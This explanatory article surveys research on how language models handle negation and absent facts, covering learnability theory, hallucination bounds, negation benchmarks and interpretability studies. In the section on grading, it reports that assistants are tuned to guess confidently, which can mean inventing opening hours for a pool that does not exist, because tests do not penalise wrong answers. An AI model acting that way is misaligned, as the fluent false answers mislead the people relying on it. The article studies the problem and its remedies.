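In one possible world, every town on an endless list has a pool. In each of the other possible worlds, only finitely many do. A learner hears only true statements of the form "this town has a pool". They come in any order, with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. After each one, the learner guesses which world it is in. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes, even if it doesn't know it has reached that point.

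No learner can succeed in all of these worlds. An opponent could repeat the name of the first town until the learner guesses that only this town has a pool, which it must eventually do because that might be true. The opponent then adds a second town and repeats both until the learner guesses those two, then adds a third, and so on. Together, the statements name every town, so they fully describe the world where all towns have pools. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on that world.

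The problem becomes easy if the learner can rule out the world where every town has a pool. The learner can then always guess that only the towns named so far have pools. This is the closed-world assumption, and it works here because every true statement eventually appears.

Real towns are finite in number, so Gold's theorem doesn't prove that a language model can't learn which ones lack pools. In practice, the more serious problem is that writers never mention many of the pools that exist. Gold's learner also can't use frequencies as the silence formula does, because it has no information about how often writers mention true things. Cognitive scientists have used the theorem to argue that children must have innate knowledge of language if nobody tells them which sentences are wrong. But Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about what the theorem shows, so applying it to language models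 calls for the same caution.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies Gold's approach to a program that checks a language model for false statements. The detector sees a stream of true statements and can ask whether the model would produce any given statement. It must eventually decide correctly whether the model ever produces a false one. The paper proves that such detection is possible for a collection of candidate worlds exactly when a learner of Gold's kind could identify the true world from the same stream.

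True examples cannot rule out a candidate world that contains everything true and something extra. If the true world has pools in ten towns, a candidate with the same ten pools and an eleventh will never conflict with a true statement about a pool. A working detector would flag the eleventh pool as false. A learner could then discard every candidate that conflicts with the examples or gets flagged, leaving only the true world. Such a learner is usually impossible, so the detector is too.

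Their example of this is mistaken. They conclude that no detector exists for the multiples of an unknown whole number, but a learner can identify the number by taking the greatest common divisor of the examples so far, which is certain to be correct once the number itself appears. Learning from true examples alone can therefore work when the possibilities have enough structure, though facts about which towns have pools have much less of it.

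Labelled errors make detection possible. If the detector receives every possible statement in turn, marked true or false, it only needs to check whether the model produces any statement marked false. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for any countable collection of worlds, and they take it as support for training models with human feedback. The result supports the idea that negative facts are valuable in training, but the proof assumes that someone eventually labels every false statement, and it doesn't show that a realistic number of labels would be enough.

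Producing true statements is easier in theory than recognising false ones. Karbasi and colleagues cite a proof by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that a learner can always reach a point where it produces only new, valid examples, even if it never identifies the whole language, by being selective about what it produces. A model could likewise avoid false affirmations by mentioning only well-documented pools, but it would then give no information about most towns.

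### Why imperfect classification leads to false statements

The bounds on error rates described in the introduction come from a theory that is closer to how developers train models, because it works with probabilities and a finite amount of text. OpenAI's 2025 paper derives them by turning a language model into a classifier. It assumes that every plausible statement is either valid or an error, and that the training text contains only valid ones. The classifier is tested on a mix of statements, half from the training text and half errors picked at random. It accepts a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors.

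If this classifier wrongly accepts a tenth of all errors, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it must produce one of them more than a tenth of the time. Yet they make up only a twentieth of the test, because half the test is valid statements. That is where the factor of two comes from. The full result is

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model's own statements and those in the training text are above the cut-off. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because otherwise the model could predict text better simply by raising or lowering all the probabilities above the cut-off.

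The bound works well for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong ones, but it gives no information about "Does the town have a pool?", which has only one wrong answer. For that question, |*V*|/|*E*| is at least 1, so the bound is zero or less unless the classifier does worse than chance. The paper has a separate theorem for questions with one right answer and no option to abstain. With two choices, it shows that a model must err at least as often as the best classifier that can be made by applying a cut-off to models of the same family. Neither result predicts that the errors will be false affirmations, because the theory does not distinguish "yes" from "no".

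The bound based on facts that appear only once also assumes that correct answers are random and follow no pattern. It uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version that did not include prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". Whether a town has a pool is less random than a person's birthday, because larger towns are more likely to have one, so a model could do better on pools than the bound suggests.

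These bounds are relevant to real pretrained models, which studies often find to be well calibrated, but the bounds don't make errors inevitable in a finished assistant. Later training can make a model less calibrated, as it did with GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI gives the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This program never outputs a false statement, but it is a poor predictor of text.

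### Grading that rewards guesses

OpenAI argues that assistants guess when they could abstain because of the grading described in the introduction. When a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, any answer with some chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten widely used tests that the paper examined, nine graded answers this way, and the other gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

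A lean towards saying that things exist could come from how people write tests. Guessing alone doesn't explain it, since the best guess about whether a village has a pool would usually be "no". But someone who writes "When does the pool open?" for a graded test has probably chosen a pool that exists, so a model could earn a point by naming a time but not by saying there is no pool. A model tuned on many such questions could learn to name a time. This explanation is a guess, and the proof about grading doesn't establish it.

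OpenAI proposes that tests should state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" scores zero. An answer with probability *q* of being right then has an expected score of *q* − (1 − *q*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *q* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, ten documents that don't mention a pool would justify saying "there is no pool" when *m* is 0.2, because the probability of absence is about 0.96. When *m* is 0.01, that probability is only 0.72, so the model should abstain.

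Models may not follow a stated threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, though, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave the probability that their answer was right. In an earlier test by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than if they had abstained every time.

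Changing the reward during training seems more promising. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. But a model trained this way might learn to abstain without learning to recognise an absence. If a visitor asks about the pool's opening hours, it might say "I don't know" when the correct answer is that there is no pool.

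## Benchmarks of how models read "not"

A written denial helps only if the model interprets it correctly. Researchers have tested this since 2019, usually by inserting "not" into a sentence or question and checking whether the model's answer changes as it should.

### Filling in the blank

The earliest of these tests used models such as BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them. A researcher can test what BERT has learned about birds by giving it "Birds can ___" and looking at its first choice for the blank. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) added a negation to each of tens of thousands of these sentences, most of them generated from knowledge bases.

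The larger version of BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and assigned the word a slightly higher probability after "cannot". It also completed "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog" and "Platonism is not named after" with "Plato".

Kassner and Schütze had no answer key for negated sentences, because a prompt like "Birds cannot" has many correct completions. They assumed that a sentence and its negation never share a correct answer, and counted it as a failure when a model's first choice was the same for both. In their largest group of facts, about 20,000 from Wikidata, BERT repeated its first choice 45% of the time. One version of ELMo, an older model, did so 89% of the time.

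A low score on this measure doesn't always mean that a model understood the negation. BERT repeated itself on only 0.3% of birth dates, but its completions were often nonsense, probably because people rarely write that someone was not born in a particular year. The models also had no way to abstain.

A sentence such as "A robin is not a" has no single correct ending, so *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) compared the probabilities of two chosen words. "Bird" should be more probable than "tree" after "A robin is a", and less probable after "A robin is not a". Two versions of BERT gave the true word the higher probability in every affirmative sentence and in none of the negative ones. The sentences came from a 1983 experiment in which people's immediate brain responses also failed to adjust to the "not". People would still recognise "A robin is not a bird" as false, so testing a model's first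 choice of word may be closer to testing people's reflexes than their understanding.

Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT did badly because negated sentences are rare in its training text. To test this, they trained a new BERT on artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". It reproduced about 90% of the sentences it had seen but got only about 20% of the new ones right. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly.

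The model did as badly on new positive sentences as on new denials, so the experiment shows a general failure to generalise from a very small artificial world. It isn't good evidence about negation in particular, so the model's failure on new denials, despite training on equal numbers of both, seems to be only weak evidence against scarcity as the whole explanation.

### Larger models and instruction tuning

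BERT is small by later standards, and researchers wondered whether larger models would do better. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested models ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion on six negation benchmarks. The larger models did worse on one of these, which contains negated facts such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___". The score is the share of the probability of a model's top guesses that falls on listed wrong words, such as "painkiller". That share was 0.083 for a model with 6 billion parameters and 0.172 for GPT-3.

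Truong and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to negation, and they connect this to larger models memorising more of their training text. Part of the trend may reflect how much the models know, because a small model that never learned that ibuprofen is a painkiller can avoid giving that answer to a negated prompt.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow people's requests, made more difference than model size on most of the other tasks. The table compares GPT-3 with InstructGPT, its instruction-tuned successor. In every task except the antonym task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. The table lists the three parts of one benchmark separately.

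| Task | Chance | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT with a hint about negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR (antonyms or synonyms) | 50% | 50.1% | 68.7% | 78.0% |
| SNLI-neg ("not" added to the main verb) | 33% | 26.7% | 64.0% | 67.3% |
| MNLI-neg (the same, other sentences) | 33% | 35.9% | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| RTE-neg (the same, other sentences) | 50% | 52.5% | 76.7% | 80.7% |
| NaN-NLI (only part of the sentence negated) | 33% | 46.9% | 64.7% | 68.2% |
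| MoNLI (negation with broader or narrower terms) | 50% | 54.0% | 47.0% | 40.0% |

The exception, MoNLI, matters for reasoning about absences. If a man doesn't own a dog, he may still own some other mammal. Similarly, a town with no swimming pool may have other sports facilities, although a town with no sports facilities has no pool. Truong and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT had learned how broader and narrower terms work in positive sentences and wrongly applied the same rule to negated ones.

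Instruction tuning didn't help with filling in blanks either. InstructGPT's share of wrong completions on the ibuprofen-style sentences was 0.195, slightly higher than GPT-3's. InstructGPT improved on other tasks, but its training data may have included similar ones, so it is unclear how much of the improvement reflects a better grasp of negation. In a small extra test, ChatGPT did well on difficult examples from the benchmarks, and Truong and colleagues warned that their main findings might not hold for newer models.

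### When "never" is a cue for "false"

A model can score well on negated sentences without understanding them if most of the sentences have the same correct answer. *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) exposed this shortcut with 381,300 sentences generated from WordNet, a database of word meanings. About two thirds of the sentences contain a negation. Some sentences pair a thing with something it belongs to, and others pair it with something chosen at random, so a negated sentence can be true or false.

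The models had to answer "True" or "False". The table gives the share of correct answers for each kind of sentence, with an example about bills (beaks).

| Kind of sentence | Usual correct answer | LLaMA 65B | Flan-T5 | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bills are commonly part of birds" | True | 96.3% | 86.1% | 83.1% |
| "Bills are never part of birds" | False | 3.1% | 96.1% | 85.1% |
| "Bills are commonly part of human bodies" | False | 1.3% | 94.6% | 78.0% |
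| "Bills are never part of human bodies" | True | 99.3% | 6.2% | 2.6% |

LLaMA, which had only been pretrained, answered "True" to nearly everything. Flan-T5 and Vicuna, which had further training on instructions or conversations, handled affirmative sentences well but answered "False" to nearly every negated sentence. They therefore did well on negated sentences that were false and very badly on those that were true. Testing them only on the false ones would have made them appear to understand "never".

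García-Ferrero and colleagues then trained Flan-T5 and Vicuna on about 268,000 of the sentences. Vicuna's accuracy on new sentences rose to 95.7%, above the roughly 90% of two human testers. But the improvement depended on training with both affirmative and negated sentences. When Vicuna was trained only on affirmative sentences, it got about 96% of new affirmative sentences right but only about 6% of negated ones. When it was trained only on negated sentences, it got about 96% of new negated sentences right but only 4.5% of affirmative ones. In both cases, it seems to have learned an answer for each pair of words and given that answer whether or not the sentence contained a negation.

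Fine-tuning on one kind of negation sometimes helped with another. Vicuna trained on affirmative sentences plus ones such as "Bricks are made of clay in no context" also did well on sentences with an ordinary "not". But when it was trained on affirmative sentences plus ones that negate the whole clause, it scored only 34.6% on the "in no context" kind. Training on a single relation, such as part and whole, also didn't prepare the model for all the others. Fine-tuning therefore fixed performance on sentences like the training examples, but didn't teach the model a general rule for negation.

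Later benchmarks are designed to rule out such shortcuts. For example, *Thunder-NUBench*, by Lee and colleagues, tests whether a model can tell the real negation of a sentence from alternatives that merely look similar.

### Finding what "not" applies to

To use a denial, a model has to work out its scope, the part of the sentence that the negation applies to. "The pool is not open on Mondays" denies that the pool opens on Mondays, but it doesn't deny that there is a pool. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) gave two models ten worked examples and asked them to identify the scope of the negation in sentences from real reviews. For "I do not call customer service often", the correct answer was "not call customer service often".

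The results depended heavily on the answer format. Qwen3-4B, a small recent model, got 76.0% right when it copied out the words in the scope, 69.8% when it put brackets around them, and 32.6% when it gave only the last word. A simple baseline scored between 55.7% and 56.9%. A model that can copy out the whole scope can also give its last word, so much of the variation must come from the format. When the models had to label every token with a 0 or a 1, they got nothing right.

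GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, scored 56.9% on copying, barely above the baseline. We can infer little from either model about the strongest systems of 2026. The study is more useful as a warning that models can score low on a negation test for reasons other than negation.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on words such as "probably", "might" and "must". A typical prompt states that "Savir must be at the party" and asks whether it is correct that Savir will probably be there. They negated the question with either "Is it incorrect that…?" or "Is it not correct that…?", and did the same with "invalid" and "not valid".

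Under their answer key, both versions of a question have the same correct answer. The models averaged 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with the word "not". Some of the strongest models had the largest gaps:

| Model | Prefix ("incorrect", "invalid") | Separate "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% |

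These scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, so the models must often have interpreted the question differently from the answer key. Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement, in which case "yes" means "yes, it is correct". If the key followed that reading, Sonnet would score about 82% and Opus about 79%, as high as they do with the prefix. For these two models, the gap seems to reflect how they interpret the English wording more than a failure of logic.

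That explanation fits Gemma less well, because Gemma would score about 63% on the alternative reading and so follows neither reading consistently. It also doesn't explain why the question "Is it not probable that…?" caused much less trouble across the 29 models, even though it too could sound like a request for agreement.

Many of the models also leaned towards one answer whatever the question. Hasan and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions where "yes" is correct and questions where "no" is correct, and took the lower of the two. Only nine models beat chance on this measure, or ten counting only the questions without a negation. A model that nearly always answers "yes" will get about half the questions wrong on any balanced test, whether or not they contain a negation. Hasan and colleagues also turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level where they could,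 so their scores may understate what the same models could do with more reasoning.

### "Should" and "should not"

Misreading "not" would be more serious in a rule about what to do. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The model must agree or disagree with one of two proposed decisions, "They should rob the store" or "They should not rob the store". Disagreeing with the second counts as endorsing the robbery, so a consistent model would endorse it equally often under both wordings.

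Four small open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, endorsed the proposed actions 24% of the time with "should" and 77% of the time with "should not". Elkins and Chun conclude that the models interpret prohibitions as permissions. But the models disagreed with both wordings at nearly the same rate, about 76% for "should" and 77% for "should not". They could have been ignoring the word "not", or they could have tended to answer "disagree" to everything. The models were also judging someone else's decision, so the test provides only indirect evidence about whether a model would obey an instruction not to do something.

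The commercial models were more consistent. American models endorsed the actions 25% of the time with "should" and 34% with "should not", while Chinese models endorsed them 37% and 21% of the time, respectively. Elkins and Chun's scoring reverses the answers to negated questions, so the two rates should be equal, but they describe the Chinese models' drop as movement in the correct direction.

Individual models varied widely. For each model, Elkins and Chun measured the largest difference in endorsement between any two of four wordings, on a scale from 0 (consistent) to 1 (worst). Gemini 3 Flash scored 0, GPT-5.1 0.20, GPT-5.2 0.41, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.44 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.71. Grok 4.1 scored 0.48 without reasoning and 0.23 with it. One of the four wordings was "They should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". A model might disagree with that because it sounds callous,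 which would raise its score even if it read "not" correctly.

*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) extended the audit to 23 models. Reasoning made some model families more consistent but helped others less, and in some scenarios it made the answers less consistent. So reasoning seems to help with negation, but not reliably. Developers have released newer models since these tests, and the scores may not apply to them.

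### Are the questions unnatural?

In 2022, Reto Gubelmann and Siegfried Handschuh argued that researchers had underestimated models by testing them on bare negated sentences, without the context that would make the negation natural. For example, a speaker would have little reason to deny that a robin is a tree, since nobody is likely to believe it. They also objected that a sentence such as "Birds cannot ___" tests knowledge of the world along with negation. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) explains that Gubelmann and Handschuh therefore put a context sentence before the one with the blank, which gave the model all the information it needed. Some models then responded to negation much better than others.

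Ettinger had found early support for this objection. The larger BERT gave the true word the higher probability in every negative sentence chosen to sound natural, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", but in none of the less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ___". The natural set had only 16 items, though, and Ettinger suspected that its sentences were easier mainly because similar ones were more common in the training text.

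Later results also give the objection some weight. The two human testers judged that a speaker might plausibly produce only 20% and 46% of a sample of García-Ferrero and colleagues' sentences. Barreto and Jana, in *This is not a Disimprovement*, improved accuracy on negated sentences with distractors by up to 25.14% just by adding a warning or a persona to the prompt. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that adding a negation shifts models' probabilities in a consistent direction even when the final answer is still wrong, an effect that a test scoring only the final answer would miss.

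But unnatural wording can't explain all the failures. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* used the improved design and still found many limitations in how models understand English negation. Flan-T5 got nearly all sentences like "Bills are never part of birds" right and nearly all sentences like "Bills are never part of human bodies" wrong, though the two are about equally odd. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that when a question was negated, current open and closed models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?" That question is strange, but a person who understood it could easily name another city.

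The objection is strongest against the early fill-in-the-blank tests and questions like "Is it not correct that…?", and much weaker where the question has one clear meaning and the model still gets it wrong. Ordinary leaflet sentences such as "The town has no swimming pool" are more natural than almost anything in these benchmarks, so the scores may underestimate how well models handle them.

### Misreading "not" and not knowing what is absent

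A wrong answer to a negated question can come from misreading the negation or from not knowing the fact. Kim, Koo and Lim, in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, criticise earlier studies for testing negation and factual knowledge separately, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an error. The cause is unusually clear for Flan-T5. It correctly rejected 94.6% of affirmative sentences like "Bills are commonly part of human bodies", so it could usually recognise that the thing was absent, but it went wrong when a sentence expressed the same absence with "never".

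The benchmarks above put the negation in the prompt and check what the model does with it, so they can't detect when a model invents opening hours for a pool that doesn't exist.

Researchers could separate the two causes by asking "Does the town have a pool?" for each town, then asking again after supplying the sentence "The town has no pool". If a model is wrong the first time and right the second, it lacked the fact but could read the denial. If it is wrong both times, it may have misread the denial, or it may have answered from what it learned in training instead of from the supplied sentence.

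## How negation and unfamiliar names are processed inside the network

If a model answers "Madrid" when someone asks "What is not the capital of Spain?", the word "not" may have had no effect inside the network, or an effect too weak to change the answer. The answer alone can't show which. But with open models, researchers can record every number the network computes, change some of them and see what happens to the answer.

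A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates it in several dozen steps, or layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token of "What is the capital of Spain?" can pick up information from "Spain". Units called neurons then process each token's list separately. After the final layer, the last token's activations determine the probabilities for the next token. To find out what a part of the network does, researchers can switch it off (ablation), swap in its output from a different prompt (patching), or add or subtract a fixed pattern of activations (steering).

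### "Not" has an effect but often loses

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhejian Zhou and colleagues tested six open base models, which are pretrained but not further trained as assistants, with roughly 7 billion parameters each. They put 162 questions into four different wordings to make 648 negated prompts, and paired each with an affirmative version. For example, "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" should lead to "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" should lead to "dog". A model got the negated prompt right if it gave "dog" a higher probability than "frog".

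The models were right on 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in 95% to 98% of pairs, the negated prompt made "dog" more likely relative to "frog" than the affirmative prompt did. For example, if "frog" is 100 times as likely as "dog" after the affirmative prompt and only twice as likely after the negated one, the odds have shifted a lot in the right direction, but the model still gets the negated prompt wrong.

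Comparing only two words is a somewhat harsh test, because a model might favour some other animal that isn't an amphibian. Averaging over several right and wrong answers for each prompt raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 53% and 64%, which is still far below accuracy on affirmative prompts.

To find out what was overriding the negation, Zhou and colleagues restricted the attention heads in the later layers so that the last token could draw information only from itself and from the first token, which carries no meaning. Heads that aren't contributing anything useful tend to attend to the first token anyway, so this is a fairly gentle way of switching them off. In Llama 3.1, applying the restriction from layer 17 of 32 onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. Mistral improved from 45.2% to 65.9%, and the other four models improved by between 8 and 16 percentage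 points.

So attention in the later layers was promoting "frog" even though earlier layers had already responded to "not". The researchers call this a shortcut because it follows the association between "amphibian" and "frog" and bypasses the negation. They picked the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts they used to measure the gains, so the gains might be smaller on new prompts. About a third of the negated prompts also stayed wrong, so the shortcut can't be the only problem.

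Switching off attention in a few layers of Llama 3.1 around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while doing the same around layer 17 increased it. The layers that handle negation therefore come just before those that override it. Switching off attention in much later layers made little difference.

The developers of OLMo 2 released copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining, so the researchers could see when the problem began. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in pretraining, then partly recovered and levelled off, which suggests that the model learned the association before it learned to overcome it. But the researchers traced only OLMo 2 and did not examine its training text. The result shows that pretraining can produce the shortcut, but not that a shortage of denials was the cause.

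### Building a representation of "not an amphibian"

A network could handle "not an amphibian" by lowering the probability of every amphibian, or by building a representation of what is left, such as mammals and birds. Zhou and colleagues found signs of both mechanisms in Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but the second was more prominent.

In the early layers, attention heads copy information about "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4 of Llama 3.1, a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from that word's activations whether the prompt contained a negation. Around layer 14, other heads pass information about the whole phrase to the last token. The output of these heads made "solid" more likely for "not gas", and "inland" more likely for "not located near the ocean". Neurons in later layers then raise the probability of particular answers.

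Another language model checked the promoted and suppressed words for every prompt. It found words related to the negated phrase among the ten most promoted, in at least one layer, for more than 80% of the prompts, and words related to the original concept among the most suppressed for just over 30%. The comparison is rough, since one related word in any of nine layers was enough to count, and far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia".

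### Models repeat the answers they are sure of

Yoon and colleagues studied negation that rules out a single answer, as in "not the capital of Spain", rather than a whole category, as in "not an amphibian". They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six existing benchmarks on facts, logic and images. After discarding negated questions that were ungrammatical, ambiguous or changed the meaning in some other way, they had 105,048 pairs.

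A negated question counted only if the model had answered the original correctly, so failures couldn't be due to not knowing the original fact. The table gives averages across the benchmarks. Llama and OLMo were tested only on the four benchmarks without images, so their averages aren't strictly comparable with those of the other models.

| Model | Original questions right | Answer changed after negation |
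|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% |

When the models changed their answers, between 87% and 98% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city. The models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. One would expect the opposite from a person, since being sure that Madrid is the capital should make it easier to rule Madrid out.

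Each model also had favourite answers to negated questions of a given type. If its favourite city was Paris, it did better on "What is not the capital of Spain?" than on "What is not the capital of France?" In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, the model was less likely to change its answer when the original answer was also its favourite.

### Suppressing one answer and promoting a favourite

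Yoon and colleagues examined the internal processing of four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, to see how negation works when it succeeds. Information from "not" first goes to the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11, and then reaches the last token in layers 22 to 25. Little of it passes directly from "not" to the last token.

At layer 22, adding a negation changes the last token's activations in much the same way whatever the question. The individual changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to their mean, where 1 would mean that they all pointed in the same direction. The researchers call this shared change the negation signal. When they subtracted it at layer 24, Gemma 3 12B returned to its original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they left the activations alone. The signal therefore helps cause the change of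 answer, though subtracting it often didn't undo that change.

After the signal arrives, three things happen:

- Some attention heads take less information from "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". In successful cases, one such head reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%.
- Other heads take more information from the words that specify the type of answer, which keeps the model looking for a city.
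- Certain neurons promote a favourite answer of that type, such as "Paris".

In a test of this, resetting five attention heads and 256 neurons to the values they had without the negation restored the original answer in 56.3% of cases. The neurons tend to promote similar candidates whichever answer the question rules out, so the method fails when the top candidate is the one the model should avoid.

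In other failures, the same changes occur but are too weak. The head that cut its attention to 8.6% in successful cases cut it only to 17.2% in failures. When the researchers doubled the changes in the 256 neurons, Gemma 3 12B stopped repeating its original answer in about 41% of failed cases. Its new answers were not necessarily correct, because the doubling mostly lowers the probability of the original answer and slightly lowers that of the alternative too.

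It remains unproven that confident answers survive negation because the network retrieves them more strongly. If so, retrieval should be stronger in failures than in successes. The researchers measured how much the selected heads supported the original answer before the negation, and found no sign of stronger support in failures in any of the four models. Subtracting the negation signal also had less effect outside the Gemma family. In Llama 3.1, subtracting it at layer 24 had no effect, and subtracting it at an earlier layer worked better but still had a smaller effect than in Gemma.

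### Training a stronger correction

If the correction is often too weak, training might strengthen it. Yoon and colleagues designed a method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), that demands a bigger correction when the model was more confident in its original answer. It works with logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. For each possible next token, the training target is

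target score = original score + β × (negated score − original score),

where the original and negated scores come from the model before this training. When β is 1, the target is just the model's existing response to the negated question. A larger β exaggerates whatever change the negation already caused. The method picks the smallest β, up to a limit of 20, that makes some other token beat the original answer by as much as the original answer had beaten its nearest rival.

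In a made-up example, "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" scores 6 on the original question, so Madrid leads by 4. On the negated question, Madrid falls to 8 and Paris rises to 7, so Madrid still leads by 1. With β at about 2.67, the targets are 4.67 for Madrid and 8.67 for Paris, which puts Paris ahead by 4. Training moves the model towards these targets and penalizes it for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

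The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from one benchmark, PopQA, and compared ALiT with three existing methods. On new PopQA questions, ALiT raised the share of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.6%. The table shows the results on the other five benchmarks. Variety is the share of answers that differ from the most common one.

| Training | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind | Variety |
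|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Imitating a supplied alternative | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Penalising the original answer | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Preferring the alternative to the original | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

The other methods changed slightly more answers than ALiT, but models trained to imitate an alternative relied on a few stock answers, and the last two methods often produced answers of the wrong kind. ALiT avoided both problems, and the model's average score on four general tests fell only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

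ALiT's success suggests that the model already had most of what it needed to process "not". But the training doesn't teach it new facts about what is absent.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to late attention heads that override a negation the network has already processed correctly. Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the processing itself, which they say is too weak or promotes the wrong answer. Both explanations could describe the same competition between a signal for the original answer and a signal for the negation. If so, weakening the first signal and strengthening the second should both help, and each study found that its own remedy did.

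The studies also seem to differ on whether networks mainly build a new meaning or mainly suppress the old answer. Some of this difference probably comes from their questions. The familiar idea of a solid or a liquid can stand in for "not a gas", but no such idea can stand in for "not Madrid", so a network may have to suppress Madrid and fall back on a default answer. The studies also used different measures. One looked at which words the middle layers promote, and the other at how much each part of the network changes the final answer.

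Researchers still disagree about whether the later layers contain a separate shortcut. When Yoon and colleagues took failed cases and removed what five attention heads were taking from words like "Spain", Gemma 3 12B still repeated its original answer 94.9% of the time. This is evidence against those five heads being a powerful shortcut, but Zhou and colleagues made a much bigger change by switching off all attention from a certain layer onwards. Zhou and colleagues also studied base models, while Yoon and colleagues studied models that had been trained further. Running the same ablation on the same questions in both versions of Llama 3.1 would be a fairer comparison.

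Both studies looked inside models with no more than 12 billion parameters, using short prompts with one explicit negation. The larger commercial models in the second study made the same kind of error, but only their developers can check whether the cause is the same. A denial in a council leaflet may be hundreds of words away from the question, and the routes these studies traced from "not" to the answer may work quite differently over that distance.

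### Truth directions and negated statements

Researchers also test whether a network distinguishes true denials from false ones. They feed a model many true and false statements, record its activations and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If a probe can do this by measuring how far the activations lie along a single line, researchers call that line a truth direction. A direction that really tracked truth should work as well for "Paris is not in Australia" as for "Paris is in France".

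Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that early probes did not reliably classify negated statements. They used an existing method to train small neural networks as probes on the activations of LLaMA 30B. The probes classified about 82% of ordinary scientific statements correctly but only 37% to 41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%.

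Guessing would get about half right, so these probes had probably learned something that correlates positively with truth in affirmative sentences and negatively in negated ones. It may be association, since "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together whether or not the sentence contains "doesn't".

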